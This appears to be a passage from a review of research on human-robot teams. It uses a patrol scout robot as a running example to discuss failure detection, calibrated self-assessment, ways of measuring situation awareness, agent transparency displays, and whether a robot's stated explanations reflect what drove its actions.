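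Podolinsky and colleagues set their alarm level to meet two limits at once, one on false alarms and one on failures that the detector doesn't catch in time. If the data can't support both limits, the method gives no alarm level, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the limits. When it did give one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of these runs, compared with at most 21% for methods that always give an alarm level. Podolinsky and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as precise rates, since there were so few runs. Giving no alarm level is still useful, because a team that gets no guarantee knows to keep checking.

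Knowing both error rates also lets us calculate how often an alarm is right. As with the scout's "blocked" labels, this depends on how common failures are. If the scout's detector caught 80% of failures and gave false alarms in 20% of successes, about 73% of its alarms in tall grass would be right, but only 17% on roads.

VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp, from a list of ten. Including this in a message could make it more useful than a general warning. But on new tasks with the real robot, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always choosing the most common kind.

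Other recent detectors are meant to reduce the need for recorded failures or token probabilities. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recorded failures. It measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data, and whether successive plans for the next few movements contradict each other. Relying on distance has a weakness, as *SAFE* notes of similar methods, because a robot may succeed at an unfamiliar task. The scout might cross the marsh without trouble while its alarm sounded throughout. *VLAConf* (2026) also starts by measuring similarity to successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to convert that similarity into a probability. It works on models that have no token probabilities because they produce continuous movements.

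### Whether better self-assessment improves trust

Warmsley and colleagues directly tested how self-assessment affects people. Participants worked with two image classifiers, both 80% accurate, in separate sessions of 50 images each. One classifier used its raw class probability as its confidence, and the other used the second network described above. For each image, the participant saw the picture and a message that the classifier did or did not need assistance, and had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The classifier's label and confidence appeared only after this decision, and the participant then rated their overall trust so far.

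Eight people took part in the first round.

| First round, average per session | Raw probability | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the classifier was right (under-reliance) | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Classifier mistakes left uncorrected (over-reliance) | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Reported trust | – | about 34% higher |

All four differences were statistically significant. A second round, with eight participants, used predicted trust to help decide when to ask for assistance, which is a form of adaptive cue. Trust was about 52% higher with the second network, and reliance and team accuracy improved again.

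Higher trust does not always match a classifier's accuracy better. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time, so a 34% rise from 60 to 80 on the 100-point scale would have matched trust to accuracy, while the same rise from 75 to 100 would have produced serious overtrust. People's behaviour is more informative than the rise in trust. If they had simply become more trusting, they would have taken over less often but missed more of the classifier's mistakes. Instead, needless takeovers and missed mistakes both fell by about half, so people were relying on the classifier more selectively.

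Even this doesn't establish that their trust was calibrated. Participants decided whether to take over without seeing the classifier's label, and their main clue was the request for assistance. Someone who followed every request would have made fewer errors with the better classifier even if their trust had never changed. The experiment is good evidence that accurate self-assessment improves reliance, but weaker evidence that trust matched reliability.

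The study also differed from a patrol with a robot. The partner was an image classifier, the pictures were clear, and the participants could have named every object themselves. A soldier who can't see the ground under the grass has much less information for judging a robot's report that it doesn't need help. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the study took place, and had experience with AI.

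A larger experiment shows how much harm bad confidence scores can do. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right half the time. The confidence level shown with it was high for right answers and low for wrong ones in 8 puzzles, the reverse in 7, and medium in 5.

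Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the stated confidence matched whether the advice was right, and by 2 points when it didn't. Misleading confidence made people more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and much more likely to reject right advice when their own answer was wrong. Every participant got the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. The test was also more extreme than ordinary miscalibration, since even a perfectly calibrated robot that reports 80% confidence will be wrong one time in five.

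Nobody told the participants that some of the confidence levels were misleading, and they seem to have barely noticed. On a four-point scale, they rated the advice 2.21 for usefulness when the confidence level was appropriate and 2.09 when it was reversed. They rated advice given with high confidence 2.48 and advice given with low confidence 1.87. A human teammate may therefore find an overconfident robot more helpful than one that correctly reports low confidence.

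## What the human teammate needs to know, and how that knowledge is measured

An accurate self-assessment helps the patrol only if the teammate understands it and can use it to make a decision. The scout's display could show hundreds of facts, from motor temperature to the height of the grass, but a person on the move has time to read only a few. Designers must choose which facts to show, and researchers must choose which to ask about when they test a teammate's situation awareness.

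### Working back from decisions

Goal-directed task analysis is one way to decide what the human teammate needs to know. The analyst starts with the person's goal, lists the decisions needed to reach it, and works out what the person must perceive, understand and foresee to make each one. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) applies this method to a person guiding a swarm of robots towards a target within a time limit. One decision is whether enough time remains to send many robots close to the target. To make it, the person needs to know where the robots are and how much time is left, and to foresee how many robots can get near the target in the next few seconds.

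For the scout's teammate, a central decision is whether to accept a label or send someone to check it.

| Level of awareness | What the teammate needs to know |
|---|---|
| Perception | What the label is, and whether the stretch is road or tall grass |
| Comprehension | Labels are right about 95% of the time on roads and 60% in grass |
| Projection | How soon the patrol will reach the stretch, and how long a check would delay it |

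A teammate deciding whether to check the scout's label needs to know the terrain only if it changes that decision. Suppose that acting on a wrong label delays the patrol by 20 minutes on average, and that a check catches every mistake. With error rates of 5% on roads and 40% in grass, accepting a label without checking causes an average delay of 5% × 20 = 1 minute on a road and 40% × 20 = 8 minutes in grass. If a check takes 3 minutes, the teammate should check in grass but not on roads, so they need to know which one the scout is on. They don't need to know the terrain if a check takes 30 seconds, because they should always check, or if it takes 10 minutes, because they should never check.

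### Why more awareness is not always better

*A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) argues that the level of awareness a person needs changes during a mission, and that more is not always better. Much earlier research assumed otherwise on both points. The researchers interviewed 16 people who had worked with robots repeatedly, in settings that included search and rescue, apple picking, aircraft manufacturing and surgical training.

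All 16 participants said that the awareness they needed changed during a mission. Fifteen linked it to how much the robot could do on its own, and 14 to how critical or difficult the task was. Unfamiliar or changing surroundings required more attention, while a robot that consistently reached its goals required less. But autonomy didn't always reduce the burden. Two participants who had used a robot that could change its own level of autonomy sometimes had to work out whether it had switched and whether the switch made sense.

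In the framework, required awareness is a band that rises and falls over time, and the person's actual awareness is a line that should stay inside it. Senaratne and colleagues name five ways the two can differ.

| Gap | What it means | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The person notices late that the robot needs help | An operator busy with another task was slow to notice a robot waiting for new sandpaper |
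| Loss | The person fails to notice at all | A robot went into a concrete ditch while its operator was attending to another robot |
| Inaccuracy | The person misreads the situation | Operators forced a slow robot up a rocky slope, and it rolled over and broke the drone on its back |
| Incompleteness | The person knows only part of what they need | An operator couldn't explain a robot arm's odd path, because its software chose at random among eight solutions |
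| Excess | The person tracks more than the task requires | None |

The empty cell matters because the framework differs most clearly from the older view in treating excess awareness as a problem. Participants agreed that nobody needs to follow every robot in detail, but they gave no specific case in which knowing too much had caused harm. Their unanimous answer about changing needs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the interviewers explained situation awareness beforehand and asked how the required level fluctuates. Fourteen of the 16 participants worked in robotics research or engineering, and none was a novice. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the ways awareness can fail than of how often it fails.

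Reducing the demands on the teammate may also help, even without a better display. Six participants coped with heavy demands by slowing robots down or doing one task at a time. An artist who realised they lacked awareness ran a robot at 25% speed. The patrol could similarly halt the scout at the edge of the grass, which would give the teammate time to catch up but delay the mission.

The Automotive Research Center's *Estimating and Calibrating Situation Awareness for Improving Human-Robot Teaming Performance*, a University of Michigan project with US Army partners, started from a similar hypothesis. It proposed that each person's desired level of awareness depends on the context and warned that too much information can reduce awareness.

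### Awareness of the surroundings, the robot and the team

A teammate may see where the grass is without knowing that the scout has entered it. Researchers can miss this if they ask only about the surroundings. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a comparison of augmented-reality and mobile interfaces, used three questions about the surroundings and three about the robot. The surroundings included a remote-control car and an overhead obstacle. Topics for the robot questions included the robot's heading and which part of the room it would enter next.

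Separate scores for knowledge of the surroundings and knowledge of the robot are more useful than an average. A person who scores 3 out of 3 on the surroundings and 0 out of 3 on the robot gets the same average as someone with the opposite result, but the two people need different information.

Teams complicate this further because one member may know a fact that another needs. The National Academies committee uses Endsley's definition of team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness is narrower, covering only the degree to which members have the same awareness of what they all need to know.

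Suppose the scout's operator needs to know its battery level and the terrain, while the driver of a truck behind it needs to know the terrain and the width of the track. Only the terrain is a shared requirement. If the operator knows the ground is soft but the driver does not, team awareness is poor even though the operator has the crucial fact. If both think the scout is on a road when it is in grass, they agree but are both wrong. Researchers therefore need to compare the operator's and driver's answers with the truth as well as with each other.

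The committee reports that team awareness and shared awareness have both predicted team performance in several studies. It lists how much awareness people and AI systems need to share as an open question. In the scout's case, the robot's software may have recorded "dirt track" while the teammate can see grass, and neither can correct the other until they discover the difference.

Human teammates can learn what they need to know through communication, but prior knowledge can help when the radio fails. Arsha Ali, who worked on the Michigan project, summarises one of its experiments in *Research Interests*. In that experiment, shared mental models, meaning a common understanding of how the team and its task work, were critical to team awareness when communication was limited. A teammate who already knows that the scout does badly in grass relies less on being warned each time.

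### SAGAT: freezing the task to ask questions

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests what a person knows at a particular moment. In a simulated patrol, the procedure would be:

1. The researcher writes questions based on the decisions the teammate has to make.
2. At a moment the teammate can't predict, the researcher freezes the simulation and blanks the display.
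3. The teammate answers from memory.
4. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record, then restarts the mission.
5. After several freezes, the researcher calculates the share of right answers at each level of awareness.

Here is one question per level for a freeze in tall grass, with the scout heading towards the stream.

| Level | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What kind of ground is the scout on? | Tall grass |
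| Comprehension | If the scout labelled 10 stretches like this one, about how many labels would be right? | 5 to 7 |
| Projection | If nobody intervenes, where will the scout be in two minutes? | The low ground by the stream |

On a road, the right answer to the second question would be 9 or 10. Suppose a teammate gives these answers over four freezes:

| Freeze | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
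|---|---|---|---|
| 1, road | Right | "9", right | Right |
| 2, tall grass | Right | "9", wrong | Wrong |
| 3, road | Right | "9", right | Right |
| 4, tall grass | Right | "9", wrong | Right |
| Score | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The overall score of 9 out of 12, or 75%, doesn't show the main problem, which is that the teammate always knows what ground the scout is on but expects 9 labels in 10 to be right everywhere. A clearer map won't help, but a message about reliability in grass might. Two freezes in grass are too few to be sure, because someone who answered the comprehension question correctly half the time in grass would get both wrong one time in four.

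There is considerable evidence that situation awareness matters for performance. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. This finding supports the general idea more than any particular measure of awareness, and the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many studies found no link.

SAGAT's great advantage is that it checks answers against the facts. But a real patrol can't stop at random, and the questions may change what the teammate pays attention to. A teammate asked about the ground once may watch it more closely for the rest of the mission. Blanking the display also makes SAGAT partly a memory test. Someone who knows where to look for the terrain, and looks whenever it matters, may still answer incorrectly when the screen is blank.

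### SPAM: asking during the task and timing the answer

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) keeps the task running and the display visible. The human teammate first gets a prompt to accept a question when they are ready. Once they accept, the question appears and the researcher times the answer. The delay before accepting indicates workload, and the time taken to answer indicates awareness.

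Suppose two teammates answer correctly that the scout is in grass. One takes 1.5 seconds and the other 6, because they have to search the display. Both would get the same mark for accuracy, but the times suggest that the first was keeping better track of the robot. Under SPAM, someone who doesn't memorise a fact but can find it at once also gets credit.

*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* used a similar approach with pilots controlling several drones. Researchers asked where the aircraft were and measured how quickly the pilots' gaze responded, to see how additional drones affected awareness. Slower responses need careful interpretation, because a pilot with more drones may have lost track of them or may just have more places to look.

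People also differ in how fast they read and react, so a researcher needs a baseline time for each person. SPAM doesn't stop the mission, but its questions take attention away from the robot and can hint at what to watch. Even a brief question could be dangerous under fire.

### SART: asking people to rate themselves

The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is the easiest of these measures to use. After the mission, people rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. The usual formula is:

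SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a teammate who watched the scout closely rates understanding 5 out of 7, demand 6 and supply 5. The score is 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. A colleague who wrongly believes that the labels are reliable everywhere finds the mission easier and rates them 6, 2 and 4, for a score of 6 − (2 − 4) = 8. The colleague knows less about the robot's limits but scores twice as high. This is a serious problem for research on trust, because overtrust can make a mission feel both easy to understand and undemanding.

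Senaratne and colleagues add that people judge themselves against their own past experience instead of what the mission required, and that a rating given afterwards depends on memory. A single score for the whole mission also can't show when awareness dropped.

Even so, *Comparison Of Sa Measurement Techniques In A Human-Robot Team Task*, an exploratory study of three measures, found that SART best captured the elements of awareness that helped people perform the mission. The researchers advised against disregarding the other two. SART may have an advantage because it includes spare attention, which can itself improve performance. People may also rate themselves higher when they know that a mission went well. A measure can therefore predict performance without accurately measuring what someone knew.

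### Estimating awareness from gaze and behaviour

A robot that adjusts its messages to its teammate's awareness needs to estimate that awareness during the mission without asking. The teammate's behaviour offers some clues. An observer can rate what the teammate does, or a researcher can count mistakes, but a mistake may come from a faulty sensor instead of poor awareness. Measuring the delay between when a robot needs help and when the teammate responds is more precise, because it shows when the gap in awareness occurred.

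In *HRI-SA*, Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such delays from eye movements. Thirty participants supervised simulated robots that searched a tunnel and a cave for signs of casualties. The robots needed help with low roofs and narrow passages, and participants also had to verify the objects the robots found. In the cave, participants supervised two robots but saw the camera feeds of only one, which made delays in helping the other more likely.

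Every five seconds, a machine-learning model predicted whether the participant was failing to perceive a need for help. Recall is the share of real delays that the model detected. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, and F1 combines the two. The precision figures below are approximations calculated from recall and F1.

| Information used | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
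| Eye tracking | 88.9% | 67.6% | about 55% |
| Eye tracking and context | 91.5% | 80.4% | about 72% |

The models detected most delays, but nearly half the alarms based on eye tracking alone were false. Each false alarm could lead the robot to interrupt someone who already knew about the problem. Adding basic contextual information made a large difference.

These figures measure only perception, not whether participants understood what they saw. The delays are also an imperfect measure of awareness, because the researchers timed them until the participant dealt with the problem. Someone who noticed a request but finished another job first could look like someone who hadn't noticed.

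Senaratne and colleagues describe a study from the Michigan project, *Estimating Situation Awareness for Human-Robot Teaming* (Ali, Robert and Tilbury, 2025), in which participants carried out a simulated reconnaissance mission with two ground robots. The researchers classed awareness as high or low based on whether help requests occurred when the person needed to intervene. A statistical model then predicted the class from eye movements and performance on a secondary task, with 74% accuracy.

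That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common each class was. If awareness were high in 70% of cases, a model that always predicted "high" would be 70% accurate. Senaratne and colleagues raise two other problems. The model used data from just before each event instead of during the delay, and the test could include data from people whose other data was used to train the model. Accuracy might therefore be lower for a new teammate.

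According to *Research Interests*, Ali and colleagues later built a system that estimates awareness in real time and changes the robot's behaviour in response, and in their experiments it improved both awareness and performance. On the patrol, such a system could repeat the warning about grass if the teammate had missed it and stay quiet otherwise.

### How trust and awareness affect each other

Awareness should help calibrate trust, because a teammate who knows that the scout does badly in grass has a reason to trust it less there. People interviewed in 2025 said that an accurate mental model helped them foresee where a robot would struggle. The Automotive Research Center writes that earlier work showed that awareness can increase trust and team performance. But as with transparency, more trust is an improvement only where the robot is reliable enough to justify it.

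The comprehension question about how many labels would be right measures a belief about reliability. If a researcher counts the answer as a measure of awareness and then asks, "How much do you trust these labels?", the two answers will probably be related simply because the questions overlap. To show that awareness changes trust, researchers have to vary what people know and then measure trust separately.

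Trust also affects awareness, since an overtrusting teammate may check the robot less often. Suppose a teammate looks at the display every 10 minutes and the scout takes 2 minutes to cross the grass. If the crossing is equally likely to begin at any point between looks, the teammate has a 20% chance of looking during it. Looking every 2 minutes would guarantee at least one look during the crossing.

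Seven of the 16 people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed linked trust to awareness. They described operators who became overconfident and disregarded what was happening. Undertrust led some operators to "babysit robots unnecessarily" and lose sight of the wider mission. An undertrusting teammate might therefore score well on questions about the robot but badly on questions about the surroundings.

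These accounts make the effect plausible but don't measure it, and the participants may have remembered the cases that best fitted the explanation. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that complacency-prone people can be better at detecting failures, so a general tendency to trust machines may not have the same effect as overtrust in a particular robot.

An experiment could separate the effect of trust on situation awareness from the reverse effect by changing trust while keeping the robot and its messages the same. For example, researchers could tell half the teammates that another patrol's scout robot had got stuck, then compare how often each group looked at the display and how well it answered questions about the robot and the terrain.

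## What the robot says about itself, and what that does to awareness and trust

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in their 2014 Army report, is one guide to what a robot's interface should show its human teammates. It sets out what to display to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows.

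| Level | What the interface shows | The scout's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "In tall grass, heading for the stream. Next stretch passable." |
| 2 | The reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them | "Avoiding the road because it is exposed. Ground ahead looks smooth, but grass can hide ditches." |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | "At the stream in 2 to 3 minutes. Label right about 6 times in 10." |

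Endsley's levels build on each other, since a person has to notice the grass before understanding what it means, but a message can skip a level. In Chen and colleagues' example, a person making an urgent decision may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. "Next stretch passable, right about 6 times in 10" is enough for a patrol leader to decide whether to send someone ahead. The reason for avoiding the road would take time to read and wouldn't change that decision.

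A robot's reasons matter more when its teammate knows something the robot doesn't. If the scout reports that it is avoiding a road because it is exposed, a leader who has just heard that friendly troops hold the hill above can send the scout back to the road, where its labels are right 95% of the time. Without the reason, the leader might never learn that the detour is unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues warn that transparency should sometimes lower trust. This applies to the scout's level 3 message, which should make an overtrusting teammate more cautious in the grass.

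The wording of such a message can affect how people interpret it. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but looks fivefold when given as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. Studies disagree on whether frequencies such as "6 times in 10" help people more than percentages do. People also tend to take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss than as a gain, so a patrol could decide differently after reading "wrong 4 times in 10" than after reading "right 6 times in 10", even though the estimate is the same. Chen and colleagues therefore advise military designers to show the chance of success.

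### The Autonomous Squad Member

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, ran an early test of the model. College students watched a map on which a simulated ground robot followed a fixed path with a squad, and they answered questions about what it was doing. The analysis covered 45 students, 15 for each of three displays:

- Status icons for the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications.
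- The same icons, plus coloured zones that marked helpful or hazardous terrain, shelling and communications.
- All of this, plus predicted resource levels and shading for uncertainty.

| | Status | Status and zones | Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers to questions all groups could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Trust before and after (scale of 11 to 77) | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
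| Workload (scale of 0 to 100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

Awareness barely differed between the three groups on questions they could all answer. Students who saw the zones scored about 80–85% when asked why the robot's resources had fallen. The others, whose status display didn't contain the answer, scored 31%. Workload did not differ significantly.

The result for trust is also weak. The change in trust over the session varied with the display (p = 0.045), but no two displays differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A second trust questionnaire showed no such effect (p = 0.68). The groups' average trust already differed by up to 7 points before the mission began, twice the largest change during the mission. Boyce and colleagues say the study is best treated as a pilot.

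Boyce and colleagues predicted that more transparency would raise trust, although the 2014 report, by several of the same researchers, had warned against expecting this. They also didn't vary the robot's reliability, so nobody can tell whether a trust score of 60.7 was closer to the right level than 52.7.

Students with the fullest display seem to have ignored much of it. When asked which parts they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 named the current status icons, and none named the predictions or the uncertainty shading.

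A later experiment produced clearer results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of research based on the SAT model, describes a study by Selkowitz and colleagues in which each participant used four versions of the robot's display while also watching for threats. Predictions helped people understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate its next actions. They didn't improve people's knowledge of its current state, and adding information about uncertainty didn't help further. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Workload did not differ across the displays.

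Trust was also highest with the display that included predictions but not uncertainty. The same display can therefore increase both awareness and trust, though this result doesn't show that the extra trust was deserved.

### Choosing plans for several robots

An agent that is sometimes wrong provides a better test, because participants then have a reason to reject its advice. The 2018 review describes two such studies, in which students commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. A software agent suggested plans, and each student decided which to carry out.

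In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues compared basic plan information from an agent, the same information with reasons, and a version that also included predictions and uncertainty. With the fullest version, participants were best at accepting the agent's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They took no longer to decide, their workload didn't rise, and they reported more trust in the agent's ability to suggest and make decisions.

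Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a changed interface, and tested predictions with and without uncertainty. Performance was again highest when the screen showed all the information. This time people took longer to respond but reported no higher workload. The new layout moved much of the information from the map to a separate area below it, which may explain the delay.

Reporting uncertainty helped here but not in the later Squad Member study. The difference may lie in the task, since information is useful if it can change a decision, as with the scout's terrain. Someone choosing between two plans can use the fact that one depends on doubtful information, while someone who only monitors a robot has less use for it.

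Both planning studies are good evidence that a well-informed person relies on an agent more selectively, but weaker evidence for the SAT model's separate levels. Mercado and Stowers added the levels in order, so neither study tested a display with actions and outcomes but no reasons, the combination Chen and colleagues had suggested for urgent decisions.

### When an extra detail does harm

RoboLeader is a software agent that helps one person manage several robots. In two experiments by Wright and colleagues, also covered in the 2018 review, participants guided a convoy and handled other tasks while RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

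In the experiment where participants knew little about the alternative route, they accepted bad recommendations less readily and chose better routes when given the reason, with no increase in reported workload. When the age of the information was added, the results were similar to those with no reason.

Of the three groups, the one that saw only the reason had the lowest trust and performed best. The SAT model predicts this kind of result, but researchers studying transparency mostly don't look for it. Choosing the display with the highest trust score would have meant choosing one of the two with worse performance.

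The extra detail was only two words long, so information overload probably wasn't the problem. The review suggests that the detail's meaning was unclear. Fog seen an hour ago may have lifted, and the participant had no way to tell whether it had. If the scout reports "stream flooded, 6 hours ago", the patrol leader faces the same problem. An estimate of the chance that the stream is still flooded would be more useful.

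Too much text can also overload people. If the scout reaches a new stretch every 30 seconds and its full message takes 12 seconds to read, the teammate will spend 40% of the time looking at the display. A 5-second message would reduce this to about 17% and leave more time to watch the ground.

In Wright and colleagues' other experiment, participants received information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasons helped little there, and when it gave them, people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others. Reasons may help mainly when they add information the person doesn't already have.

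### Explanations built from the robot's own probabilities

In most of these studies, researchers decided in advance what the agent would report. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, had software write the explanations. Their simulated robot scouted buildings for gunmen and chemical weapons using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method of planning when some important facts are hidden. It works as follows:

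1. The robot holds a probability for each hidden fact, such as whether there are gunmen in a café.
2. Readings from its camera, microphone and chemical sensor change these probabilities.
3. For each possible recommendation, "safe" or "dangerous", the software works out the likely effects on the teammate's health and on the time the mission takes.
4. The robot makes the recommendation with the best expected result.
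5. A template turns part of the calculation into a sentence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

The teammate then chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. A confidence figure helps people weigh the chance of a mistake against the time the gear takes, as the patrol does when deciding whether to check a label. People may reasonably wear the gear even when the robot reports "safe".

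Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each person worked with one of six robots on three missions. Three of the robots were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they called some dangerous buildings safe. In each group, one robot gave only its recommendation, another added its confidence, and the third described what its sensors had found.

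| | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the faulty robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Trust in the faultless robot's ability | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Correct decisions with the faulty robot | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Correct decisions with the faultless robot | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Missions completed with the faulty robot | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

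Explanations strongly affected how well people used the faulty robot. Its recommendations were wrong about one time in six, so someone who always followed them would have been right about 83% of the time. People with no explanation did worse than that, and people who saw the robot's confidence did better. Seeing the confidence helped because the faulty camera often disagreed with the other sensors, which lowered the robot's confidence when it was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference with the faultless robot.

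Trust seems to have matched the robot's reliability less well when the robot gave confidence messages. Without explanations, people trusted the faultless robot 2.08 points more than the faulty one, which regularly missed gunmen. With confidence messages, the gap was 0.03 points. Trust therefore had almost no resolution, Lee and See's term for how precisely trust reflects differences in capability.

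Whether this was overtrust depends on what people were rating. If they were rating only the recommendations, trusting both robots equally was a mistake. But people who saw confidence figures made correct decisions about as often with the faulty robot as with the faultless one, so both robots may have deserved similar trust as sources of advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty robot earned more trust by being more useful. A questionnaire about the robot in general can't distinguish trust in each recommendation from trust that the robot will warn people when it might be wrong.

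The ratings of understanding deserve more suspicion, since the researchers didn't test what people actually understood. With the faulty robot, people who saw a confidence figure rated their understanding of its decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those who got no explanation. But people can't tell from "78% confident" how the robot reached its conclusion, let alone that its camera was broken.

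### What the evidence looks like across studies

The average benefit of transparency is less clear than the best experiments suggest. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in a meta-analysis and couldn't conclude that transparency improves task performance. Ten studies may be too few to detect a small benefit, and the effects may have differed in direction across studies, as they did within the RoboLeader experiments.

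The link between awareness and performance has more support. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. This doesn't show that a given message will raise awareness or be worth the time it takes to read.

In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a 2018 review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara treats performance, response time, awareness, usability and workload as separate outcomes. This is sensible because improving one can worsen another. Bhaskara cites work by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy improved trust and target identification but slowed decisions and raised workload. Those drawbacks might be acceptable for an analyst at a desk but dangerous for a patrol under fire.

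### Task context compared with explanations

A display can describe the situation instead of the machine's reasoning. The scout's display would then show "tall grass, wet ground" rather than "passable because the surface looks smooth". *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared the two approaches in a recommender system, which is software that suggests a decision.

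The 180 participants played the commander of a spacecraft and decided whether to land a probe on Mars. They studied six charts of the planned descent, made an initial decision, saw the system's advice and then made a final decision. The advice was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. One group got only the charts and the advice. A second group first reviewed the weather, navigation signals and entry angle. A third group got a one-sentence explanation that cited two or three of the charts, and the fourth got both the review and the explanation.

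People made the correct final decision in about 70% of trials without help and about 80% with any of the three kinds. Final agreement with the system didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.11), but agreement is a poor measure of good reliance. With advice that is right in 6 of 10 cases, two people can agree with it equally often and get very different results:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement | Correct decisions |
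|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective person | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 60% | 10 of 10 |
| Unselective person | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 60% | 2 of 10 |

Srivastava and Feigh report that people who saw the context over-relied on the system less often and were better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. People who saw only an explanation were slightly more likely to change their decision to match the advice. The explanations could easily have this effect because they always supported the system's suggestion, even when that suggestion was wrong.

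However, the comparison was not quite even. The system failed in certain weather, and only people in the context groups saw the weather, so they had the one fact they needed to predict its mistakes. The others had to infer a pattern from charts. The study resembles the case of the scout in grass, where the terrain explains most of the errors. It is less relevant to a robot that fails for reasons no one can see from outside, such as a loose cable.

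The evidence that context reduces overreliance is promising but weaker than it first looks, partly because of problems with the design and statistics. The data for the group with no help and the group with context alone came from earlier experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned across all four groups. People who saw the context also had to judge whether conditions were risky before they looked at the charts, and that extra step might have helped by itself. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for the effect on changes of decision, but the F value of 3.469 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

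### Raising and lowering trust in a social robot

Researchers sometimes call it calibration when a robot raises or lowers trust on purpose. Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, tested five strategies in a guessing game between a person and a 32-centimetre humanoid robot. The person could win a chocolate and stood to lose it by guessing wrong. The robot went through the strategies in the same order with everyone:

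1. It showed that it was competent and knew the rules.
2. It showed awareness of the situation by referring to objects in the room.
3. It admitted its limitations and described how it processed information.
4. It violated trust by being mean or playing against its partner.
5. It apologised and behaved well again.

Twenty-four people took part, but technical problems left only 14 for the analysis. Their trust, which they rated after each stage, was lower after the violation than after the first stage (p = 0.005) and rose again after the apology (p = 0.01). Moral trust, which concerns the robot's intentions, fell significantly after the violation, while the fall in trust in its performance was not significant (p = 0.07). This difference makes sense because rudeness doesn't affect a robot's ability to perform pantomime.

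The experiment shows that a robot's behaviour can raise and lower trust within one session. It can't show whether these changes brought trust closer to the right level, because the researchers didn't measure the robot's reliability. An operator controlled the robot remotely, so its statements about its own abilities were scripted. The stages also came in a fixed order, so trust might have recovered after the apology partly because the unpleasant stage had ended.

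The third strategy, in which the robot admitted its limitations to prepare people for errors, is the most relevant to the scout. Jelínek and Fischer expected this admission to reduce trust, but they don't report a separate test of whether it did. They single out transparency for further study.

### Explanations that don't reflect what drove the action

All of this assumes that the robot's stated reasons are its real ones. They were in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because the sentences came directly from the probabilities and sensor readings behind each recommendation. This isn't guaranteed in newer robots. Some vision-language-action models write a chain of thought, which is text about the scene and the plan, before they produce a movement. That text may sound sensible or improve the movement without having determined what the movement was.

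An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Suppose the scout turns left and reports "turning left to avoid a ditch". If the scout still turned left after someone filled in the ditch, the ditch was probably not the reason. A faithful explanation can still be inaccurate. If the scout mistakes grass for a dirt track and plans accordingly, its report of "dirt track" is faithful but wrong.

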